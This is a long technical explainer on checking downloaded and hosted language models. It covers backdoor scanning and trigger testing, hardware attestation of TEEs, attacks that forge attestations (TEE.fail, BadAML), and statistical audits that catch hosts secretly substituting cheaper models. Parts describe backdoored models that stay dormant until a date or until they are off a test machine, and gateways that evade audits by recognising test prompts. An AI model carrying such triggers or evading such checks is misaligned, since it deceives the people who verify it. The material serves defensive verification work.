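The evidence from detectors supports Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 advice to "establish provenance before behavior". The best test for edited weights needs the originals, which the contractor can't find without knowing which model it has. Knowing the exact version also lets the contractor use other people's test results and act on later reports of a fault.

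The guidance gives another reason for caution about behavioural tests: fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A copy that writes excellent summaries may have lost protections that the developer's tests had confirmed. The guidance recommends recording a missing signature as an open risk, which is more practical than rejecting every unsigned model if someone is responsible for reviewing the risk.

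The argument against relying on provenance is that customers must then trust the organisation that vouches for the file. In Business Today, Ranjan Pal and two co-authors point out that frameworks such as SLSA shift trust "from the artefact to the attestor". F5 Labs, a security research group, says that most open-weight developers don't disclose their training data, so customers can't check whether a supplier deceived the developer.

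Both points are right, but they don't justify checking behaviour first. Establishing provenance first lets a contractor concentrate on the developer and its suppliers instead of everyone who could have altered the file. Basic safety checks shouldn't wait for this, however, because a contractor can refuse to load a pickle file without knowing who made it.

### An order for taking in a new model

Once the contractor has checked the signature and the origin records, it can take in a new model in five steps.

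1. **Check the format.** Accept weights in safetensors, or in a GGUF file that the contractor converted itself. List everything else in the folder, and have somebody read the custom code and the chat template. Specify exact versions and hashes for the serving software too.
2. **Scan the files.** Use a pickle scanner on any pickle file that the contractor can't avoid, and treat a file that the scanner can't read as a failure. A person should review each alarm. If the base model is available, compare the weights with it.
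3. **Load the model in isolation.** Use a machine with no confidential documents, credentials or network connection. Record any attempt to start another program, open unrelated files or contact an outside address. A clean result is only moderately reassuring, since malicious code can wait for a later date or check whether it is on a test machine.
4. **Test its behaviour.** Run the full weights and the 4-bit copy on the same sample documents, including very long ones, and repeat some tests with the system date changed. Repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, compression or update. If a backdoor scanner supports the model, try the triggers it suggests.
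5. **Restrict its permissions.** Give the model only what its task requires. Microsoft's advice for agents is to run the code they write in an isolated area, limit outgoing network traffic and require human approval before they run commands or change permissions.

The last step is unusually easy for this contractor, because a model that summarises documents doesn't need a command line, an email account or stored passwords. Without them, a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's would have no credentials to steal and no tool for sending them. A backdoor could still make the model leave an important fact out of a summary, so staff should check the original document before they base a decision on the summary.

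## Attesting the hardware that runs a model

When the contractor's server is busy, its documents go to a hosted API, and the host could lie about the weights and software it runs. Hardware attestation gives the contractor evidence that the host should not be able to fake.

The usual TEE for a large model is a confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers divide each server into virtual machines managed by a program called the hypervisor, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything in the virtual machines' memory, including prompts. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are TEEs that enclose a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a separate security processor on AMD's chips creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor, which can therefore read only encrypted data. The chip also detects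 tampering with that memory, but it can't stop the hypervisor from switching the machine off, so the contractor needs another way to get urgent summaries.

### The exchange in order

Suppose the host runs Brief-70B in an AMD confidential virtual machine. Intel's version uses different names and details but works in much the same way. Before the contractor's software sends a document, the two sides go through these steps:

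1. The contractor's software sends the virtual machine a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The virtual machine asks the chip for a report and supplies 64 bytes to go into it. It can use 32 bytes for the challenge and 32 for a hash of the public key that secures its network connection.
3. The chip adds the measurement, which it computed when the virtual machine started, along with its firmware version and security settings. It then signs the whole report.
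4. The contractor's software checks the signature against a certificate for that particular chip and firmware version. It follows the chain of certificates up to AMD's root certificate and checks AMD's list of revoked ones.
5. It compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also confirms that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough.
6. It confirms that the key securing its connection is the one in the report. If so, the connection ends inside the virtual machine that the chip measured.

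The chip builds the measurement one page of memory at a time:

$$d_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(d_{\text{old}},\ \text{hash of page},\ \text{address},\ \text{type},\ \text{permissions})$$

Each result goes into the next calculation, so changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value.

A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine chip. The other checks each block a different trick.

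| If the contractor doesn't check | A dishonest host could |
|---|---|
| The challenge | Reuse a report from before it changed its software |
| The root certificate, against its own stored copy | Sign a false report under a root certificate it made up |
| The revocation list | Use a key that AMD has withdrawn |
| The firmware version | Use firmware with known vulnerabilities |
| The debugging setting | Inspect the virtual machine's memory |
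| The measurement | Run any software it likes in a genuine TEE |
| The connection key | Present a report from some other machine |

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid TLS identity (the certificate behind an ordinary encrypted web connection) and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. If the report contained only the challenge and not the connection key, an impostor could forward the challenge to a genuine machine, present that machine's report as its own and read the documents. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that putting the server's certificate in the report prevents this unless the matching private key leaks. TLSLatch, the tool proposed in *Session Attestation*, also ties the evidence to the current connection, without changes to the application.

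The contractor's current setup would fail this check because its connection ends at the gateway, whose key isn't in the host's report. If the gateway did the check instead, its operator could still read the documents. The contractor could connect directly to the host, or encrypt each document with a key from the host's report so that the gateway carries only ciphertext. It could also require the gateway to run in an attested TEE.

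### Getting the weights into the evidence

According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement typically covers the boot firmware, the operating system's kernel and first files, the start-up options and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything that loads later from a disk or the network. A host would normally load Brief-70B's 140 GB of weights after launch, so it could replace them with a cheaper model's weights without changing the measurement.

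One remedy is to write the root hash of the approved weights into the measured software, which then refuses to load any others. The measurement changes with every release of the model, so the contractor has to approve a new value each time. Another remedy is for the software to hash whatever weights it loads and list the result with the challenge and the connection key. A hash of that list fits in the report's 64-byte field. The contractor can then compare the root hash with the one the developer signed, and so match the hosted model to the files on its own server.

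Both methods rely on the measured software to hash the weights correctly and then use those same weights. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that attestation certifies which software is installed but doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Their system attaches a proof to each result, showing that particular code ran with a particular model. It added only 0.83 milliseconds, but they built it for microcontrollers, whose protected memory is typically tens of kilobytes. The result doesn't show that the added time would be small for a 140 GB model.

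### Adding the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects the main processor's memory, but a large model runs on a GPU with its own memory. Without further protection, the host could read documents as they move between the two.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) pieces together how it works, partly from NVIDIA's patents and a conference talk. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, first agrees on a shared secret with a security processor on the GPU. Both derive keys from this secret to encrypt the data they exchange. Another unit on the GPU appears to produce an attestation report, signed with a key derived from identities built into the silicon.

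The contractor therefore has to check two reports, one from the AMD or Intel main processor and one from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's report can show that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode. The contractor relies on the software in its virtual machine, which the main processor measured, to confirm that this GPU is the one attached to the virtual machine. If the processor's report is false, the GPU's report could come from a different computer.

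The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on configuration. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without protection on the same server, using NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% with unmodified standard serving software. A host would need about 67% more GPUs to make up for a 40% loss, compared with 3% more for a 3% loss.

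Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay each time the processor gives the GPU an instruction. If protection adds 1 millisecond to a step that takes 20, the step takes 5% longer. If the host handles enough requests together that the step takes 100 milliseconds, the same delay adds 1%. The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so this part is larger for a model split across several GPUs. The protection did not affect the GPUs' computing speed, energy use or usable memory.

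Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation tools, so independent replication of the 1–3% figure would be useful. Work on NVIDIA's previous generation found larger obstacles. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important source of delay, and another in which loading a different model took longer with protection on. A host that keeps one model loaded would mostly avoid the loading delay.

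### Why the source code has to be public

Suppose the measurement in the report is `7c1d...`. The contractor learns nothing from this value without knowing which software produces it. If the expected value comes only from the host, a match shows only that the host is running the software it said it would run.

To get an independent value for the measurement, one party has to publish the source code and another has to build it and calculate the value. Free tools can calculate it for AMD's chips from the firmware, kernel, start-up files and options, but every component needs a reproducible build. Asad and colleagues warn that a timestamp in a program or a dependency without a fixed version is enough to change the result.

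The contractor could instead accept any software signed by an author it trusts. AMD supports this with an optional block of data that contains the expected measurement and is signed before launch. The chip won't start a virtual machine that doesn't match, and later reports identify the signer's key. This saves the contractor from tracking every new version. But if the host signs the measurement, the contractor still has to trust the host.

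The big cloud providers fall short of independent checking. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compared them in the first half of 2026:

- Google publishes its firmware as a finished program and signs its measurement, but doesn't publish the source. Outsiders can confirm that they have Google's program, but not what it does without taking it apart.
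- Microsoft puts a layer of its own software beneath the customer's operating system, and the chip measures that layer. The source is public, but outsiders have no way to confirm that the running program was built from it.
- Amazon's Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory as AMD's and Intel's TEEs do. Amazon signs the attestation itself, so the customer trusts Amazon throughout.

The post also describes an attack called BadAML. A host gives each virtual machine tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain code that the operating system runs with access to private memory. If the measurement leaves out the tables, a host can insert malicious code in them without changing the value that the contractor checks. Even if the firmware's source were published, the contractor would still need to know which inputs the measurement omits.

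### Keeping the weights encrypted until a machine passes

Suppose the client asks the contractor to run a private model on its own server, and the model's developer worries that somebody will copy the files. The developer can act as the relying party, like the manufacturer in Birkholz and colleagues' example, and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works. The software that will run the model requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the key to decrypt the weights. The processor's attestation, and the GPU's where the developer requires one, ties the challenge to the measured software and to a temporary encryption key.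 The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything matches the conditions the developer signed, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can open it.

The developer can also withdraw access later by having the broker refuse the next request for a key. A machine already running the model has the key in its memory, so withdrawal probably takes effect only when the machine has to request the key again. A separate draft submitted to the IETF also has a broker act on attestation results, so that existing clients and servers don't have to change.

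The standard comes with 91 public tests, all of which pass. They check the protocol's logic using made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a developer's code could pass every test and still misread the report from a real NVIDIA GPU. The public demonstration is even further from real use, because the broker and the model's software run in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Anyone adopting the standard should repeat that exchange on the machines they plan to use.

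Under this arrangement, the contractor couldn't read the weights, so it couldn't compare them with a suspected ancestor or look for edited neurons. It would need the developer or an outside auditor to do these checks. It should also ask to see the source code of the software that decrypts the weights, because that software will handle its documents.

Key release protects the weights on other people's machines, but it doesn't stop a developer's employee from copying them before they are encrypted. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, addresses the wider problem with 262 security controls adapted from a US government catalogue. They are meant to protect weights from organised cybercriminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects an organisation to take six to 12 months to implement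 the controls.

Level 3 is the middle of RAND's five security levels. The report that introduced them identified 38 kinds of attack and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For the highest level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Level 3 concerns theft of the weights, so a host that meets it could still read every document the contractor sends.

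### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge hardware attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment, most of it second-hand, at less than $1,000. Earlier work had put it at about $170,000.

The attack is possible because server chips, to protect large amounts of memory quickly, encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time. An observer can't read the encrypted data but can recognise when a value repeats. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and used the repetitions to work out secret keys.

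On a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust status, researchers extracted a key that vouches for the keys used to sign attestation reports. They could then sign reports containing any measurement they chose, even though the software was running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as coming from their own. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

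For the contractor, this means a forged report could pass every check in the exchange. The forger can include the right challenge, the expected measurement and its own connection key, and the signature will be valid. The attacker doesn't have to break into a data centre, because a dishonest host could buy one Intel server, extract its key in private and forge reports for all its other machines. Help Net Security points out that encrypted weights have the same weakness, because nobody can tell from a valid signature that the key has been stolen.

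SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies say such attacks are outside what their products protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms and leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing chips with an update. According to the Ritual engineer's post, AMD planned no firmware update.

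This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud provider's guards but not every administrator. It is much less reasonable for a service that advertises protection from the company holding the machine. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that advertise this protection, some of which let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location.

### Asking who holds the machine

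Since the disclosure, the main response has been to check a chip's location or owner as well as what it runs, and several schemes do this.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK signing keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD only; apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
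| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance | Requires costly checks, such as visits to the machine, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Research prototype |

TEE Anchor relies on each chip's unique identifier. The organisation signs a certificate for every chip it manages, and the contractor's software compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from their own server, the check fails because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation hasn't certified. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra delay on Intel machines. He had no suitable Arm hardware, so he used an emulator for the Arm tests.

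In the first half of 2026, the Ritual engineer wrote that Intel's ownership tool hadn't shipped and that Google offered no signed statement tying an ordinary AMD or Intel confidential virtual machine to its data centres. By September, according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping its tool as part of its attestation software. A host that couldn't prove its location a year ago may therefore be able to now.

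An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. If the contractor distrusts the host and the host vouches for its own machines, the endorsement adds almost no assurance. It is more useful when a small company runs the model on machines in a large cloud provider's data centre. The provider's endorsement then shows that the small company couldn't have attached anything to the memory.

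Physical security doesn't prevent every theft of attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's "Milan" server processors derive their attestation keys. Asad and colleagues note that anyone with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware doesn't help. AMD has patched the flaw the attack starts from, but the contractor can't tell which chips had their secrets extracted before the patch. Since AMD's reports include the processor model, the simplest precaution is to refuse reports from Milan chips.

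### Who still has to be trusted

With a sound attestation, the contractor no longer has to trust the cloud provider's hypervisor, its remote administrators or the other customers on the same server. It still has to trust the chipmakers, usually two, to have kept their root keys safe and written secure firmware. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD also keep key material for each chip, which a government could order them to hand over, but calls this speculation.

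The contractor also has to trust whoever has physical possession of the machine. Asad and colleagues observe that this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts the company to hold the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. The distinction matters because a physical attack is harder to hide than a software one. Somebody has to bring equipment past the guards, attach it to a working server and retrieve the results, whereas one administrator might be able to change software without help.

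Users also have to trust the developers of the measured software. An attacker who exploits a bug in it after launch won't change the measurement, and some attacks can infer secrets from the timing of a program's operations. The software may also be designed to send documents elsewhere, which attestation alone doesn't prevent.

Some customers also trust a verifier without realising it. Microsoft offers a service that checks the chip's evidence and returns a signed verdict. A customer who uses it relies on Microsoft's signature instead of the chip's. The contractor should check the evidence itself, using its own copy of the chipmaker's root certificate and an expected measurement that didn't come from the host. If the host can't supply source code that somebody else has rebuilt, the contractor should hold back its most confidential documents until its own server is free.

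## Checking which model a hosted API serves

If the host doesn't offer hardware attestation, the contractor sees only the text that comes back. The host could answer most requests with Brief-70B and send the rest to a smaller, cheaper model, while charging the Brief-70B price for all of them. The contractor couldn't detect this from any single summary, because a smaller model can often write a good one.

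Some sellers appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. According to Guan's (2026) summary in *AEX*, the study identified 17 such services, and 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check. Fingerprinting only infers the model from its answers, and these sellers were unofficial, so the figure doesn't show how often established hosts substitute models.

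### Why honest hosts give different answers

The contractor has Brief's weights, so it could send the same prompts to the host and to its own server and compare the answers. But a model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so even two runs on one server differ. Outputs can also differ between servers when the model always picks the most likely token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with two small models and 100 prompts, and the output of commercial APIs never exactly matched their own. They suspect that differences in GPU arithmetic and serving software are the cause.

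The contractor could instead compare how often each kind of answer occurs, but an honest host can change those frequencies too. Suppose that at some point in a summary, Brief gives "report" a probability of 70%, "document" 20% and "memo" 10% at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the same weights would give 91%, 7% and 2%. Hosts may also exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition, store the weights at lower precision or add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's request), usually without documenting it.

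A test that compares the host with one reference setup will flag some honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the host with a range of setups that honest hosts might use.

### Scoring a batch of answers

API-TAIL needs only the returned text and a copy of the claimed model. The contractor runs each answer through its own copy of Brief and records the probability Brief assigns to each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so "report" has a surprisal of 0.36 and "memo" 2.30. If Brief generated the word, the surprisal would average 0.80, with a variance of 0.49.

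For an answer of *L* tokens, let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token *t*, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance that Brief's own choices would produce at temperature *T*. The answer's score is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

This score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than Brief's own writing. If every position had the probabilities in the example, the score would pass 3 once the surprisal averaged 0.39 above the expected level in a 30-token answer, or 0.11 above it in a 400-token answer.

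The contractor doesn't know the host's temperature, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one that brings the total score of all *N* answers closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

An honest change of settings tends to make all the answers more surprising, or all of them less so, and the fitted temperature absorbs most of that shift. When the host substitutes another model for a few requests, those few answers still stand out. The contractor counts them:

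$$K=\#\{r: z_r(\hat T)>3\}$$

If honest scores followed a normal curve exactly, about one answer in 740 would exceed 3, and the contractor could raise the alarm at two in 200. Penalties and system prompts don't act quite like a change of temperature, so the real limit has to be higher. To find it, the contractor generates answers with its own copy under each honest setup *c* and simulates many audits. For each setup it finds the 95th percentile of the count, and it takes the highest of these as its threshold:

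$$\tau=\max_c\, q_{0.95}(K\mid c)$$

It flags the host if *K* exceeds *τ*. Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 setups per experiment and got thresholds between 5 and 8 for 200 answers.

### An audit of 200 requests

Suppose the contractor sends 200 requests and the host diverts 10% of them to a substitute model. The substitute then produces about 20 of the answers, usually between 12 and 28. With a threshold of 5, the contractor raises the alarm only if at least six answers score above 3. If none of Brief's own answers do, the alarm depends on how often the substitute's answers do.

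| Share of the substitute's answers that score above 3 | Expected count | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2% |
| 30% | 6 | 56% |
| 50% | 10 | 94% |

A substitute that writes very much like Brief will therefore probably go unnoticed, even though it wrote one answer in ten.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they believed were serving the advertised model, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They relied on the hosts' documentation and a short test of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting, so there may have been some undisclosed substitution, though probably little that the method can detect.

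Detection was tested by mixing real API answers from cheaper models with answers generated from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. The other three settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model at the same size.

| Who served Qwen3.6-27B, and how | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
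|---|---|---|
| Another provider, answers of up to 30 tokens | 33% | 62% |
| Another provider, answers of up to 400 tokens | 69% | 93% |
| Its developer, answers of up to 30 tokens | 42% | 71% |
| Its developer, answers of up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% |

In the last setting, detection never rose above 7%, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. The other provider's copy was much easier to detect under the same kind of request, so the way a host serves a substitute can hide it. The contractor can't fix this by sending more requests, and a pass doesn't prove that every answer came from Brief.

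### What an alarm can mean

An alarm doesn't prove substitution either, because the host may be serving the right model with settings that the contractor left out of its calibration. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from their calibration, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and even with the full calibration they flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. The contractor should ask the host for its settings before the audit and calibrate with them.

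The contractor also has to decide whether a 4-bit copy of Brief counts as a substitute. The calibration included some low-precision weights, and 4-bit endpoints passed on short answers. On long answers from Gemma, the test flagged 4-bit endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, although most of those endpoints also didn't apply the requested temperature. If the contractor is paying for full precision, its contract should specify it, and the contractor should leave low-precision weights out of the calibration. The published detection rates wouldn't apply to the recalibrated test.

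In the study, API charges for an audit came to less than 16 cents, and scoring 200 answers took two to eight minutes on one GPU, not counting calibration. Brief is more than twice the size of the models tested, so scoring its answers would take longer. The study's prompts were ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, so the contractor should calibrate on documents like its own. The contractor can audit the answers to its real requests because the scoring happens on its own server, and the host then has no special test prompts to recognise.

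### Simpler tests

A customer cannot reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only a family name and developer, not their size or precision, and that a system prompt could make many of them claim to be Llama. Some models misidentify themselves even without such a system prompt. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

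Text classifiers can distinguish many unrelated models by their style, but they fail when the substitute is a compressed copy. Cai and colleagues trained several classifiers to separate four models' answers from those of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Standard benchmarks did little better. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A dishonest host could also recognise the published questions and send only those to the genuine model.

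Model equality testing compares two collections of answers statistically. One version counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, written *k*(*x*, *y*), and computes

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where *x* and *x′* are answers from the reference model, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the host. If answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and answers from different sources agree at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two collections many times to see how often chance produces a value that large. In Cai and colleagues' trial, once an 8-bit copy wrote only 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance.

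Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, ranks each of the host's answers among 100 that the auditor generates locally. When Mei and colleagues calibrated both methods on the same range of honest setups as API-TAIL, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The researchers had adapted both methods for the comparison, so the methods may still work for a host that discloses its exact settings.

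### Evidence that needs the host's help

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. The contractor could compare these with the values from its own copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods, sensitive enough to reveal compression or a small version change. But the values also vary with hardware and serving software, and a host can withhold them. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none, and no provider returned more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That limit may make substitution much harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues restricted their scoring to the top 20 tokens, detection in one long-answer setting fell from 69% to 8%, because the tokens that best reveal a substitute are often ones to which the claimed model assigns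 a very low probability.

Reasoning summaries offer another possibility. Some hosts return a short account of the model's reasoning alongside the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that an outside auditor give each model a secret list of tokens and train a small add-on that makes its summaries use them more often. The auditor later counts the listed tokens in a summary, *C*, and compares the count with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for genuine summaries of that length:

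$$Z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substituted summaries, depending on the subject, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Unlike API-TAIL, it gives a result for each response. But the main experiments used models of only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the host has to agree to run the add-on. Replacing many of a summary's words reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed the check 63% of the time.

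Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the host can also cheat more easily, by generating the reasoning summary with the genuine model and the answer with a cheaper one. The check covers only the reasoning summary, but the contractor relies on the answer.

### What remains for closed models

To compute API-TAIL's scores, the auditor needs the probability of every possible token at each position, and so has to run the claimed model. Customers can't run a closed model, because its weights stay on the developer's servers, but they can check whether a gateway gives the same kind of answers as the developer's official API. This comparison can't reveal that a developer has quietly changed the model behind its own API, because the reference changes too.

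Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits even when the choice should be arbitrary. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored ones from the official API. The comparison uses the chi-squared statistic:

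$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose the official API returns the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers and the gateway returns it in 20 of 50. If both returned 7 at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 720 in 1,050, so the auditor would expect about 34 sevens from the gateway. Across the four counts (7 or another number, from each source), the statistic is about 19.9. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than once in 100,000 audits. The auditor then combines the five results in a way that keeps one strong difference from being masked by four weak ones.

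Miao and colleagues' audits reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for the four models in their cost analysis, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. However, a change of settings can also cause an alarm, and the prompts don't look like normal requests. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of audit questions of several common kinds and misidentified only 1% of real user requests. A dishonest gateway could use such a classifier to send audit questions to the genuine model.

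An agent's choice of tools is another signal of which model it runs on. *AgentProv* (2026) compares those choices with a trusted reference and reports detecting substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested. The contractor's model uses no tools, so this method wouldn't help here.

Most of these methods are less reliable in long conversations. The customer resends the whole conversation with each message, so the later turns cost the most. In Tian's data, a gateway that switched to a cheaper model after the fourth of eight turns would save 52–61% of the bill. The cheaper model also imitates the style of the earlier answers, which makes the switch harder to detect. When a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet partway through, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. Even without a switch, a model's answers change as the conversation gets longer. Random-number questions calibrated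 on new conversations wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them.

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official API several times and ranks the gateway's reply among the official ones by how closely it resembles the claimed model's writing. With four official replies, an honest reply ranks last one time in five, so the auditor has to combine several turns. After four turns, the method detected 81% of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and the 16 official calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. When the official replies were collected two to four days late, the method rejected three of 24 honest conversations. The auditor should also choose conversations that it can safely share with a second company.

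### A signed receipt for each answer

Guan takes a different approach with AEX, a proposed addition to existing APIs that attaches a signed receipt to each response. It would work like this:

1. The contractor's software adds a new random number to its request and marks the receipt as required, so that the host must return an error if it can't provide one.
2. The host puts the request into a standard form, in which spacing and the order of fields make no difference. It hashes the request together with the random number, hashes the answer separately, and signs both hashes.
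3. The contractor recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received, and checks the signature against the key of a host it has decided to trust.

A simplified receipt might look like this:

```
issuer: api.example-host.com
request_hash: sha256:3d90...
output_hash: sha256:a41c...
random_number: 8f27...
signature: 77be...
```

If the host sends the answer in pieces, it chains their hashes together much as a chip builds its measurement, except that the chain starts from the hash of the request. The host then signs the final value, so the contractor can tell if a piece is missing or altered.

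Receipts would help detect a dishonest gateway. If the gateway changed the model name in the request from Brief-70B to that of a cheaper model, the host would sign the hash of a request that the contractor never sent, and the check would fail. Gateways sometimes have good reasons to alter a request, so AEX lets them sign a statement that links the hash before the change to the hash after it. The contractor can choose which gateways' statements to accept, but it still has to trust those gateways about what they changed. It should also require the host's signature, since a receipt signed only by the gateway gives no protection against the gateway.

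A receipt doesn't prove which model ran, because a host could answer a request for Brief with a smaller model and still sign a valid receipt. Guan states explicitly that AEX doesn't cover the weights or hidden prompts. Receipts are useful as a record. If a statistical audit later flags 200 answers, a host that signed them can't easily claim that the gateway or the contractor altered them.

AEX is also still a proposal. Guan tested it on one machine with a simulated provider, and checking a receipt took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the design works in software and that the cryptography adds little delay, but it doesn't show that any large provider will adopt it.

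### Choosing between them

| The contractor's situation | Best available evidence | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The host offers hardware attestation that covers the weights | Hardware attestation | A forged report or a flaw in the measured software |
| Open-weight model, no help from the host | Statistical audit with the contractor's own copy | A close substitute, or a small share of requests |
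| Closed model through a gateway | Comparison with the official API | A gateway that recognises the audit |
| Closed model from its developer | The contract, and signed receipts if offered | A change of model behind the official API |
| A dispute over what the host received or returned | Signed receipts | Substitution by the host itself |

Hardware attestation is the best choice when the host offers it in a form that outsiders can check, because the contractor can verify the machine before sending a document, whereas an audit can only flag a problem afterwards. The slowdown isn't a convincing reason for a busy host to refuse, since it is slight on a well-configured server. A receipt works well with hardware attestation if the signing key stays inside the TEE, because each answer is then signed by the software that the contractor checked.

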